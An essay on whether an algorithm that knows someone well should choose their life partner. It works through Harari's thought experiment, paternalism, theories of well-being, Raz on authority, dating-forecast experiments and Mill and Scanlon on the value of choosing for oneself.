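# Should an algorithm that knows a person better than they know themselves choose their life partner?

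## The question and the terms it needs

In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines a person who cannot choose between two suitors, John and Paul, and asks Google for advice. Google has read all the person's emails and recorded all their phone calls. It has their DNA, and graphs of their heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar from every date. It knows John and Paul just as well, and it has decades of statistics on millions of relationships. Google advises the person to choose John, and gives an 87 per cent probability that the person will be more satisfied with him in the long run.

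Google adds that the person will dislike this answer, because Paul is much better looking and the person was secretly hoping Google would choose him. It says that human instincts about mates evolved tens of thousands of years ago on the African savannah and give looks a weight of 35 per cent, while looks have only a 14 per cent impact on the long-term success of a relationship. Google has taken Paul's looks into account and still recommends John.

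These numbers come from a thought experiment. Harari's imagined Google attributes the 14 per cent to up-to-date studies but names none, so the figure should not be taken for a research finding. In a talk also called *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) said such scenarios were possibilities, not forecasts. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he said it is a bad idea to give algorithms authority over choices such as whom to marry, though he also thinks people will do so once algorithms choose better than the average human.

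If an algorithm judged a person's interests better than the person does, some people would let it choose their partner. Others would insist on choosing for themselves, and still others would listen to its advice and then make up their own minds. These people disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

### Three questions in one scene

The question of prudence is whether the person would be wise to defer to Google, that is, to act on its judgement instead of their own because they think it more reliable. The question of permission is whether an algorithm, or the company that runs it, may make the decision for them. The political question is whether a state may require people to accept the algorithm's choice.

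Whether deferring is wise depends a good deal on how much better the algorithm is. Let q be the algorithm's chance of picking the better partner and p the person's own chance. The difference, q minus p, is the accuracy gap. Google's 87 per cent is its confidence in a single verdict, so it does not give this gap. If the person would have picked Paul, that pick had a 13 per cent chance of being the better one on Google's figures, 74 points lower than Google's pick. That difference applies to a case where the two disagree. Where they agree, deferring changes nothing. If they disagreed in one case out of five, always with these odds, the gap over all the cases would be about 15 points.

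Even if an algorithm knows a person much better than they know themselves, that doesn't settle whether it may choose their partner. A woman's oldest friend may be a better judge of her boyfriends than she is, and she may be foolish to ignore the friend's opinion, but the friend still has no right to send a boyfriend away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry rejects as very implausible the view that an act is permissible simply because it is meant to benefit someone and doesn't affect anyone else's interests. That view ignores the means used, and any sensible view has to distinguish between helping people who have asked for help and forcing help on people who have refused it.

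The stakes are higher still when a state uses the algorithm, because it can enforce the choice by law. *Paternalism*, by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that people may interfere with anyone's liberty only to protect themselves. By that principle, a government could not order a citizen to marry John for the citizen's own good, however accurate its forecast. Someone could consistently hold that deferring to the algorithm is wise and that a private agreement to obey it is acceptable, but that a law requiring obedience is not.

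### How much authority the algorithm has

"Letting an algorithm choose" can mean anything from looking up a fact to having no say in the decision. The table lists five levels of authority the algorithm could have.

| Grade of authority | What the algorithm does | Dating example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Supplies facts, which the person weighs | She asks how couples much like her and John have fared after ten years |
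| Shortlisting | Selects or ranks candidates, among whom the person chooses | An app shows her twenty profiles out of fifty thousand |
| Naming one match | Recommends a single partner, whom the person may refuse | Google tells her to go with John |
| Binding delegation | Picks a partner whom the person agreed beforehand to accept | She signs a contract to marry whomever the program names |
| Deciding against the person's will | Imposes a partner whatever the person wants | The registry office will marry her to John and refuses to marry her to Paul |

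Answering questions, shortlisting and naming one match are all advisory uses: the algorithm suggests or ranks, and the person decides.

Engineers have long used such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, according to the role left to the user. These roles range from directing every action to only watching, reading the logs and pressing an emergency off switch. Harari has a simpler version, which Shortform's guide to his book, *AI, Humanity, and the Future of the Species*, summarises as a move from an oracle, which guides people but leaves the decision to them, to an agent, which makes decisions in pursuit of a goal they have set.

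The engineering scales mostly measure how much a machine does without help, but in choosing a partner it matters more who can say no. At the end of the scale for AI agents, the user only watches but can still switch the agent off. The last row of the table goes beyond that, because a person whom the registry office will marry only to John has no off switch.

The advisory grades give an algorithm more influence than they seem to, because a shortlist also determines whom the person never meets. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes this point about Tinder. On its account, Tinder's algorithms rate a person using their past swipes and other people's swipes on them, then suggest people with similar ratings. The user chooses freely among these suggestions but has no say over who is left out.

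When the algorithm names a single match, much depends on whether it gives its reasons. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, compares two ways of advising a partner about a job offer. A partner told only "You should" has nothing to assess, but if the adviser adds that the job would halve her commute, she can check the claim and decide how much she cares about commuting. Harari's Google does give a reason, that the person overrates looks, and the person could dispute it. A person can also approve every recommendation without thinking, which in practice delegates the choice to the algorithm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such "meaningless approvals" as a problem for agents that ask for approval only at certain points. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported on two existing AI matchmaking services, Known, a San Francisco start-up that interviews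 customers by AI voice and names a match, and a Facebook Dating assistant that finds people on request.

Delegation is binding only if the person cannot back out after meeting the chosen partner. Otherwise, the algorithm has only made a recommendation. Under binding delegation, a person who changes their mind is overridden by the algorithm because of what they agreed to earlier. The chosen partner must also agree, which is easy to miss in Harari's scene because John and Paul are both already courting the person who asks.

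The *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the one interfering believes it will benefit them. Open advice isn't paternalistic because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. A company whose app pushes profiles to make money isn't being paternalistic either, because it isn't acting for the user's good, though people may object to the app on other grounds.

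Whether an algorithm acts paternalistically does not depend only on its grade of authority. Suppose a dating company secretly hides Paul's profile from a user because it has concluded that John would be better for her. Formally, the app is only shortlisting. But the encyclopedia entry counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and the user has not consented. So if she had a right to know about Paul, the company has acted paternalistically.

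### What it means to know someone's interests

Harari's Google claims to know a great deal about the person and to know what is good for them. Software already has some of the first kind of knowledge. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash. The assistant asked whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. He was taken aback, because he does have grandchildren and the system had remembered them. A system could remember thousands of such facts and still be unable to identify which partner would be better for him.

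A person's interests are whatever is good for that person, which may differ from what is good for others or morally right. Philosophers call this well-being and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, usually sort theories of it into three kinds. The usual definitions come from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification but accepts that Parfit's is now standard. Parfit's division is enough to show that "the algorithm knows my interests better than I do" can mean quite different things.

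On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, this means the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting how long each lasts and how intense it is. On this view, an algorithm that knew a person's interests better would be one that forecast their feelings better, so it could compare the total for forty years with John with the total for forty years with Paul. Harari's sensors seem well suited to this task, but a racing pulse may be a sign of pleasure or dread. The *Well-Being* entry also records a common objection that no single feeling is common to everything people enjoy, from eating hamburgers to reading Shakespeare. Mill thought that some pleasures were also better in kind than others. If he was right, the algorithm also needs a ranking of kinds of pleasure, which a heart monitor cannot provide.

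Hedonism also gives no grounds for objecting to John's affairs if they never come to light and everyone stays happy. Many people find that hard to accept. They react similarly to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a tank in which a person floats while seeming to have wonderful experiences.

Desire-fulfilment theories imply something different about the unfaithful John. They hold that the best thing for someone is whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole life, and a wife's desire for a faithful husband goes unfulfilled if he is unfaithful, whatever she believes. If an algorithm knows her interests better than she does, that could mean it forecasts more accurately which man would give her what she wants, which is an ordinary claim that evidence could bear on. It could also mean the algorithm knows better than she does what she wants. That claim is stranger, because people normally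 have some authority about their own desires, and its truth depends on which of her desires count.

On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The list might include items like the psychologist Martin Seligman's positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On these theories, a person can forecast their own feelings perfectly, know exactly what they want, and still be wrong about their interests because they want the wrong things. An algorithm would do better only if it worked from a better list. It could not learn what belongs on the list by reading the person's emails, so in practice its designers would probably have to decide. The list might also include making one's own decisions, a possibility that the *Paternalism* entry raises. The person would then lose the value of choosing by handing over the choice,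 even if the algorithm chose well. The value of choosing is whatever good there is in making the choice oneself, apart from how well it turns out.

Harari's Google uses different standards without distinguishing them. Its 87 per cent figure concerns satisfaction, its 14 per cent figure concerns the success of relationships, and it concludes that the person would be "better off with John". A marriage can succeed, in the sense of lasting, without satisfying either partner. On an objective-list view of well-being, a satisfied spouse may still lack something important.

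### Which preferences, and which self

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. If someone keeps going on second dates with handsome men and turning down the others, their revealed preference is weighted heavily towards looks, perhaps at Harari's 35 per cent.

A reflective preference is what a person says they want, or endorses wanting, after thinking it over. The same dater may sincerely say that kindness matters far more to them than looks. An algorithm that learns only from behaviour will go by whom they date, even when that conflicts with what they say.

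A person also has idealised preferences, which are what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and reasoning well. Google's correction from 35 to 14 per cent makes most sense as a claim about these preferences, namely that the person would care less about looks if they knew the statistics. That follows only if they cared about looks as a means to a lasting relationship. If they simply enjoy looking at Paul, the statistics give them no reason to care less about his looks.

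Harari also says that human beings lack "a single inner voice or a single self", as quoted in a review of *Homo Deus* in Inference. Two selves matter for the choice of a partner. One is the experiencing self, which feels pleasure and pain from moment to moment. It lives through each evening with John or Paul but does not add the evenings up.

The narrating self is the person as someone who remembers those evenings, explains them and turns them into a life story. It is close to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "remembering self". Software has begun to contribute to the story. ChatGPT gave Blashki three themes drawn from 909 of his conversations, and it later bothered him that he had accepted them without question. Paul could be better for the experiencing self and John for the narrating self, or the reverse. An algorithm that learns from heart rates draws mostly on the experiencing self,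 and one that learns from emails draws mostly on the narrating self, so two systems that each know the person very well could recommend different men.

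## The case for letting the algorithm decide

People who would let Google choose between John and Paul need to explain why knowing a lot about someone entitles Google to decide for them. Harari gives most of an explanation in *Homo Deus*, though he spreads it over a chapter and mixes it with predictions.

### Harari's argument in steps

He begins with three beliefs that he attributes to liberalism, by which he means the outlook that treats individual feelings and choices as the highest authority. On this outlook, each person has a single authentic self, that self is free, and so people can know things about themselves that nobody else can discover. If that were right, people would have an excellent reason to choose their own partners, because nobody else would have the information. Harari replies that the life sciences contradict all three beliefs. Applied to the choice of a partner, his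 argument goes like this:

1. A person is a collection of many biochemical processes, shaped by genes and environment, with no single inner self that has the last word on what the person wants.
2. So people have no private access to their own wishes that an outside observer could never match.
3. A system that monitored these processes closely enough could know how a person feels and what they want better than the person does.
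4. The system need not be perfect. It only has to make fewer mistakes than the person, and people make terrible mistakes about whom to marry.
5. It makes sense to leave a decision to whoever makes fewer mistakes about it.
6. So once such a system exists, it makes sense to let it choose a person's partner.

The claim that people have no single self supports this argument less than Harari suggests. Even a unified self could be bad at predicting how it would feel after ten years with Paul. And if a person is a bundle of processes, it doesn't follow that anyone else understands those processes well. Harari himself says that people in the twentieth century, who on his view were also bundles of processes, were right to think that nobody knew them better than they knew themselves. In his account, the KGB could bug a person's phone but lacked the biological knowledge and computing power to make sense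 of what it collected. The argument also doesn't depend on whether people have free will, because a free choice can be a bad one.

Harari also concedes more than he has to when he says that if organisms are not algorithms, computers will be unable to understand people and direct their lives. A life insurer can forecast how many customers will die this year without any theory of what an organism is, and a matchmaking program might forecast divorces in the same way.

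The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that a system could know a person better, that it would make fewer mistakes, and that fewer mistakes are a good enough reason to hand over the decision. Harari relies heavily on medical examples to support the first claim. He describes a trial in which an iPhone controlled the insulin supply of fifty-two diabetics, and discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who had a double mastectomy in 2013 after a genetic test. She felt perfectly well, but he puts the risk of breast cancer for women with her mutation at 87 per cent, the same figure he later uses for Google's assessment of John.

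The matching numbers make the comparison with Jolie look stronger than it is. Doctors can count how many women with a mutation develop cancer, and they agree on what cancer is, but people don't agree on what makes one husband better than another. Jolie also made the decision herself after hearing the number, so her case is an example of advice.

### What Harari predicts and what he recommends

*Homo Deus* does not make clear whether Harari wants people to accept the conclusion. He writes that once a system knows a person better than they know themselves, it will be "foolhardy" to leave authority with the narrating self. He also expects medical algorithms to become so good that ignoring their advice would be madness. Both remarks sound like recommendations, but they depend on systems that did not exist when he wrote the book.

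Some of the book's most direct advice also belongs to a worldview Harari is describing, which he calls Dataism. It holds that data and the ability to process it are the highest authority. Torenberg's blog post *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)* reproduces a passage of what Harari labels "practical Dataist guidelines". People should sequence their DNA, wear sensors and share their emails, according to these guidelines, and the algorithms will then tell them whom to marry.

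When Harari speaks for himself, he mostly predicts that algorithms will gain authority rather than arguing that they should. In *A Future Without Free Will*, excerpted from his next book, he expects that authority "will probably shift" from humans to computers once algorithms understand people's feelings better than people themselves do. He was more guarded in an interview with Noema, where he said that algorithms can "allegedly" make better decisions, that their supreme authority may turn out to be just a myth that people believe, and that he was not calling Dataism good. He does plainly favour letting computers drive. In the Nautilus interview, he warned against letting algorithms decide whom to marry, but he also said that traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year and that computer drivers might prevent perhaps 90 per cent of accidents.

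Harari gives an argument for letting an algorithm choose a partner, but he doesn't endorse doing so. His remark about a myth also shows why the prediction can't support the argument, because people may come to trust matchmaking algorithms whether or not the algorithms are any good.

### Raz on when to follow someone else's judgement

The claim that a decision should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes still needs a defence, and the strongest comes from a theory about governments and courts. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority must serve the people who obey it.

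The central test in Raz's service conception of authority is the normal justification thesis. A directive, meaning an instruction that claims authority, has authority over a person if following it would help her act on her own reasons better than judging for herself would. These are reasons she has before anyone tells her what to do, such as John's kindness, Paul's debts or her wish for children. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thinks such reasons are facts and can hold whether or not the person believes in them. If Paul's debts are a reason not to marry him, they remain one even if she is sure they don't matter.

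Raz adds that the authority must base its directives on these reasons. A program that picked John because he had paid for a premium membership would fail this requirement, even if John turned out to be a fine husband. Raz's independence condition also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

Google's recommendation does not put a person under a duty to marry John the way a valid law puts people under a duty to pay tax. But Raz compares following an authority to following advice or using a technical device. In all these cases, he says, people still rely on themselves, because their own judgement tells them to follow. On this account, someone who asks Google to choose has used her own judgement to conclude that Google is more likely than she is to get the answer right.

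Raz holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was meant to settle. Google's verdict, if legitimate, would therefore not be just one more reason to choose John, even a heavy one. One ground for this view is that the directive already reflects those reasons. Suppose Google took John's kindness and Paul's looks into account before choosing John. If the person now weighs Google's verdict alongside John's kindness, she counts the kindness twice.

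Raz calls a reason that does this an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Paul's looks still count in his favour, but she should no longer act on them, because Google has already taken them into account. The exclusion covers only reasons for going against the directive. Kirby notes that Raz clarified that people may still act on reasons for following it, so she can marry John because he makes her laugh.

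### When deferring pays

Raz's test can be turned into a sum. Suppose that one of two partners is better for a woman by L units of well-being, on whichever theory of well-being is correct. As before, p is her own chance of picking the better one and q is the algorithm's. If she chooses for herself, she can expect p times L units more than the worse partner would give her, plus v, the value of choosing. If she defers, she can expect q times L and loses v. So deferring pays when

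(q − p) × L > v.

Let p be 0.55, q be 0.65 and L be 100, so that the woman does slightly better than a coin toss and the algorithm does somewhat better than she does. Choosing for herself is worth 55 units plus v, and deferring is worth 65. Deferring is therefore better if v, the value she places on making the choice herself, is less than 10. If v is 4, she comes out 6 units ahead by deferring, and if v is 15, she comes out 5 behind.

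These are averages. If a hundred women in her position deferred, 65 would get the better partner and 35 the worse one, whereas only 55 would get the better partner by choosing for themselves. The numbers are also invented. Nobody has measured v for a marriage, and it isn't obvious that the good of choosing can be measured on the same scale as the good of having a better husband. Still, the inequality shows what people who disagree about deferring must disagree about.

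The stakes also matter. If the two men were almost equally good, so that L was only 20, the same algorithm would gain her just 2 units. The more she could lose from a mistake, the stronger the case for deferring, as long as v stays the same. But v probably rises too, since most people would mind losing the choice of a husband much more than the choice of a toaster. Anyone who argues that marriage is too important to leave to human error has to consider that v may rise as quickly as L.

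The p in the inequality is the woman's own chance of picking the better partner, but Harari is inconsistent about whether the algorithm has to beat it. In *Homo Deus* the algorithm has to make fewer mistakes than "me". In his 2017 talk, Harari said it would just have to be better than the average human, which he thought would not be very difficult. If the average person's p is 0.55, an algorithm with a q of 0.65 meets this lower standard. But a woman with a p of 0.70 loses 5 units by deferring to it, even if she places no value on choosing. An algorithm could therefore improve marriages on average and still be a bad guide for the people who are best at choosing.

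The same numbers illustrate another of the grounds Raz gives in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) for letting a directive replace a person's own reasons. Suppose the woman consults the algorithm but follows her own view in half of the cases where they disagree, with no special ability to tell when her view is the better one. Her chance of getting the better partner falls from 0.65 to 0.60, and she loses half of the gain. If she overrides the algorithm whenever they disagree, her chance is 0.55, the same as if she had not consulted it.

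This reasoning assumes that she can't tell when the algorithm is wrong, but sometimes she can. If John has told her that he gambles, and his emails and bank records show no trace of it, she has information that Google lacks, and overriding it could raise her chances above 0.65. Raz's argument for full replacement is therefore strongest when the algorithm already has all the information she has, which is nearly true of Harari's Google but not of a real dating app.

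### How badly people judge their own romances

So far, p has been an assumption. The case for deferring to an algorithm depends on people not being excellent judges of their own partners, since otherwise the algorithm would have little room to improve on their choices. Three psychological experiments provide some evidence that people are not excellent judges.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students who were dating someone to rate the quality of the relationship and predict how long it would last. They asked the students' roommates and parents the same questions, then checked after six months and after a year which couples were still together. The students were more optimistic than their roommates and parents and more confident in their predictions, but their predictions tended to be less accurate, even though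 they knew the relationship firsthand.

This is the closest of the three to the question of choosing a life partner. The students' ratings of how good their relationships were tended to be better predictors of which couples would last than ratings by parents and roommates. The students had the information they needed, but didn't make full use of it when they forecast. This supports the algorithm in one way, because a program could ask people how things are going and do the forecasting for them. But the result suggests that people in love should take their own doubts more seriously, not that outsiders knew the relationship better than they did. The students were also forecasting whether one relationship would survive, not choosing between two possible partners.

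Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, tested how well women could predict their enjoyment of a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only a report of how much a fellow student had enjoyed her own date with him. Those who saw only the report made errors about half as large, yet most participants thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

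The experiment was small, with 25 forecasts in the analysis, and five minutes of pleasant conversation is very different from a marriage. Its result also supports Harari's argument less than it first appears to. He expects algorithms to outperform people because they will know each person from the inside, but the other woman's report contained nothing about the person making the forecast. It helped because people react fairly similarly to the same man. A system could therefore improve on people's forecasts by collecting reports from others, while knowing almost nothing about the people it advises. This may not work for decades of living together, where people's needs may differ much more.

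The third experiment is about how people explain their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

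Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was about a quarter. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man, for example, said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

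The researchers showed that people can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. They did not show that people don't know what they want in a partner. The participants were choosing between strangers' faces, nothing depended on the choice, and they may have found many of the pairs about equally attractive. Nor did the researchers show that any choice was a mistake, since they had no measure of which face a participant ought to have preferred. Still, their finding is a problem for a woman who rejects Google's verdict because she "knows why" she prefers Paul, and for any matchmaking program that learns about people by asking them for their reasons.

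### From a bad judge to a better one

Together, the experiments somewhat support the claim that p is lower than people think. They provide no evidence about q, because none of them tested an algorithm. The better forecasts came from parents, roommates and a fellow student, and the experiment with the photographs involved no forecasts.

A low p is not enough to justify deferring. If the woman's p is 0.55 and the algorithm's q is 0.52, deferring leaves her 3 units worse off, even if she gains nothing from choosing for herself. People who infer "it judges better" from "I judge badly" are assuming that whatever makes human judgement poor does not also affect the algorithm.

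Whether that is true depends on why people judge badly. Some errors come from bias. The students in MacDonald and Ross's study were too hopeful about their own relationships, and an algorithm could correct for that. Other errors come from later events. A husband may lose his job at forty-five, fall ill, or find religion, and neither his wife nor an algorithm can foresee this on the wedding day. An algorithm could do much better than people if most human mistakes about partners come from too much hope. If most come from unforeseeable events, p and q will both be low and close together.

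Harari's main evidence that algorithms already judge people better is a study in which a program used Facebook Likes to predict volunteers' answers to a personality questionnaire more accurately than their spouses did. But accuracy here meant matching the volunteers' own answers, so the comparison with spouses can't show that the program knew the volunteers better than they knew themselves.

Even if some algorithm had a higher q, a person would need a way to find that out. Raz came to treat this as a condition of authority itself. In a passage from the 2006 article that Kirby quotes, Raz says an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects", because people who can't form trustworthy beliefs about who has authority will follow the right one only by luck. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, and that Raz has to choose. If a person must have good grounds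 to believe that the authority is better, then following it really is an exercise of her own judgement. If she doesn't need such grounds, an accurate matchmaking algorithm could have authority over a woman who reasonably thinks it is a fraud.

The version that requires good grounds is the one that fits the case for deferring, since the appeal of that case was that the woman would still be using her own judgement. But the requirement may be hard to meet, and Placani criticises Raz's theory on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Hunches about whom to trust are not much help either, since most of the women in the speed-dating experiment trusted the worse source.

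Harari argues that people learn to trust algorithms through experience. In his talk, he described drivers who ignored Google Maps, got stuck in traffic and learned to listen to it next time. Drivers can test the app's advice twice a day, but someone choosing a life partner may test an algorithm's advice only once and may wait twenty years for the result.

She could instead look at how the algorithm had done for other people. But their marriages would also be an incomplete record, because when a woman takes the algorithm's advice and marries John, nobody sees how she would have got on with Paul. The most convincing test would randomly split a large number of volunteers into two groups, let the algorithm choose partners for one group while the other chose for themselves, and compare the groups many years later. It would need people willing to let chance decide whether they or the algorithm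 chose their spouse.

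## The case for choosing one's own partner

Many people would refuse to take part in such a trial. Some doubt that any algorithm could pick a better partner than they could, and a convincing result would leave them no reason to refuse. Others would want to choose for themselves even if they knew the algorithm did better. Their case depends on v, the value of making the choice oneself, so they have to explain what that value consists of and why it should be large.

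### Two arguments in *On Liberty*

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society should not overrule adults in matters that concern only themselves. One of his reasons is that even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false and which they may apply to the wrong cases even when true.

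That argument depends on the person knowing more than whoever would choose for them, so a better-informed algorithm would defeat it. Harari's Google has detailed information about the person, so it would not be relying on general assumptions. The argument still has some force against an app that has little data on a person beyond their own swipes and those of similar people.

In Chapter 4, Mill objects only to people forcing their judgement on someone else. He is happy for them to offer advice, and even to press it on a person who hasn't asked. Nobody is forcing a woman who asks Google to choose her partner, so this objection doesn't apply to her.

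The argument in chapter 3 does apply to her. Mill writes that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is the best one "because it is his own mode", though it need not be the best in itself. Showing the woman that Google would have found her a better husband therefore doesn't refute him.

Some of chapter 3 is still about information, though. Mill is arguing against making everyone live by the same pattern. He points out that a coat fits only if it is made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from, and asks whether it is easier to fit a man with a life than with a coat. But an algorithm that knew each person intimately could choose a partner to suit each one, and a dating company already has a large pool of people to choose from.

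His objections to following custom are also a mixture. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right for most people but wrong for a particular person. Even when a custom is good and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't develop their judgement. If an algorithm that never makes mistakes replaces custom, only the last objection remains.

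Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thinks exchanging people for these machines would be a considerable loss, because what people are like matters as well as what they do.

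It is less clear how much this adds to v for a single marriage. A woman who lets an algorithm choose her husband still has to choose her work, her friends and her politics. Mill says that people need these powers in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, so handing over one decision should do her much less harm than handing over all of them. On the other hand, looking for a partner is unusually good practice at judging people. She will need that skill after the wedding, for example to tell whether her husband is hiding a debt or just dislikes talking about money. But she could get the practice by dating for years and still leave the final choice to the algorithm.

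If good judgement is part of what makes a person's life go well, an algorithm that knew her interests would take that into account. When she asked whom to marry, it might sometimes leave the decision to her.

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes a similar argument about present-day AI. It begins with a joke from late 2024 about "Claude Boys", teenagers who take the AI assistant Claude everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. Hundreds of people online then took up the role. The essay rejects four arguments for deferring to AI. The one most relevant to choosing a partner is that people are bad at satisfying their own preferences. They eat and drink too much, and they fall in and out of love. If algorithms made them more satisfied, the argument goes, their attachment to choosing for themselves would look like one more bias.

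Cosmos Institute replies that a good life is a practice of "self-authorship", in which people develop by making difficult decisions and learning from their mistakes. If someone else did all that work for them, they would remain undeveloped even if the results were perfect. The institute also holds that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes a choice meaningful.

Self-authorship can't require every important relationship to begin with a choice. Nobody chooses their parents or their first language, and one of the most important people in someone's life may be a sister they would never have picked. Anyone who uses self-authorship to defend choosing a husband has to explain why a husband should be chosen when a sister isn't.

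### When deciding is more important than being right

Under Raz's independence condition, even a better judge has authority only over matters in which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. This leaves room to argue that people should choose their own partners even if an algorithm would choose better.

A dose of medicine only has to be right, and nobody thinks a patient loses anything by letting the pharmacist work it out. But if a man stopped making friends himself and accepted the ones a more perceptive colleague picked for him, he would seem to have lost something, even if they were excellent friends.

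The condition could allow a large enough gain in accuracy to outweigh the loss of the choice. With the earlier invented numbers, a perfect algorithm would improve on the woman's own judgement by 45 units, so she would be right to refuse only if v were more than 45. Or the condition could set a limit, so that in some matters no gain in accuracy would be enough. People who say they would never let an algorithm choose their spouse, however good it was, seem to have a limit in mind.

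One reason for people to choose their own partners is that so much else depends on the choice, including where they live and whether they have children. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. That allows them to leave some decisions to others, but someone who left this one to others would have noticeably less of a role in shaping their life. The same is true of choosing a career, however, and many people would let a good careers adviser have a large say in that.

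A better reason is that a marriage partly consists of what two people think of each other. A pill works the same way whoever picked it, but if John learns that his wife married him because a program told her to, he has learned something about his marriage, and he may well mind. People don't usually mind that their sister didn't choose them, but a spouse is different, at least in societies where people expect to choose whom they marry.

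Even so, the independence condition may be more plausible for some choices of partner than for others. If an algorithm could reliably tell that Paul would become violent, it would be strange to say that deciding for herself was more important to the woman than deciding correctly. If John and Paul would both make decent husbands, and the algorithm expects her to be somewhat more satisfied with John, it is much more plausible that the decision should be hers. The case for choosing for oneself is therefore strongest when both partners would be good, which is also when L, the difference between them, is likely to be smallest.

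### Scanlon's three values of choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains why people want to make their own choices by distinguishing three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it.

Choosing has instrumental value because it tends to get people what they will like, so that value depends on how well they choose. Scanlon's example is ordering in a restaurant. Diners who know the food and their own tastes will probably do well by choosing from the menu, but in an unfamiliar restaurant they might eat better if a friend ordered for them.

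In marriage, the instrumental value of choosing is p, the woman's own chance of picking the better partner. A perfect predictor would leave her no instrumental reason to choose for herself. A defense of choosing must also avoid counting this value twice. If she says she values choosing because she knows what she likes, that is a reason to think p is high, but it doesn't change v, the value of choosing apart from its results.

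A choice has representative value when it expresses the chooser's own taste, judgement or feelings. Scanlon gives the example of choosing a present for his wife. A professional shopper might find something she would like more, but he wants the present to come from him.

A perfect predictor can't supply this value, even if it picks what the person would have picked. Suppose a shop knows which necklace a man would buy his wife for their anniversary and sends it to her before he has thought about it. She gets the same necklace, but it no longer tells her anything about him. Similarly, if Google correctly predicted that the woman would choose John and then arranged the wedding, she would marry the same man, but she would not have chosen him.

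The woman's choice to use Google mostly shows that she is careful and trusts the algorithm. She would have made the same choice if Google had named Paul instead of John. John has reason to want to be chosen himself, and the inequality leaves out his loss because it includes only the woman's gains and losses. If being chosen is valuable as well as choosing, v understates what the couple gives up.

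The symbolic value of a choice depends on what other people would infer if someone weren't allowed to make it. In a society where adults normally choose their own spouses, denying someone that choice suggests that others consider them incompetent, which is insulting even if the spouse picked for them turns out to be a good one.

This value would also remain if the algorithm predicted perfectly, but it might not if customs changed. If everyone let the algorithm choose, doing so would not single anyone out. Nor is it humiliating to be worse than a machine that outperforms everyone, just as few people feel insulted that a calculator is better than they are at long division. The insult would be much greater if a government assigned partners only to citizens it thought likely to choose badly. It would also be greater for someone whose choice was taken away than for someone who gave it up.

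So v should include representative value, symbolic value and Mill's exercise of judgement, although they overlap and can't simply be added together. Representative value is the most secure because it doesn't depend on the woman choosing well, or on most people in her society choosing for themselves. It is greater, though, where both partners expect a marriage to express how they feel.

### The problem of trading up

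Another argument is that choosing a partner by score is incompatible with love, because someone who loves their partner doesn't regard them as the best candidate so far. Suppose Google picks John because he scores highest on the qualities that make a good husband for a particular woman. If those qualities are her reason for being with him, she would have a stronger reason to be with a man who has more of them. So if Google keeps searching after the wedding and finds Mark, who scores higher, she has a reason to leave John.

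If an algorithm scores another man as a better match for a married woman, the expense and distress of changing husbands are the wrong explanation for why she should stay. A defender of scoring might give that explanation, and it would often be true that changing husbands is expensive and upsetting, but a man would not be pleased to hear that his wife was staying with him because of the cost of moving out.

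Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that people do have reasons for loving someone, but that the main reason is the relationship itself, including the history the two people share. Suppose a woman's partner is John, and she meets Mark. Mark may be kinder and funnier than John, but he didn't sit with her in the hospital when her father was dying. Even an exact copy of John would not have that history with her. On this view, she can recognise that Mark has better qualities without having a reason to replace John.

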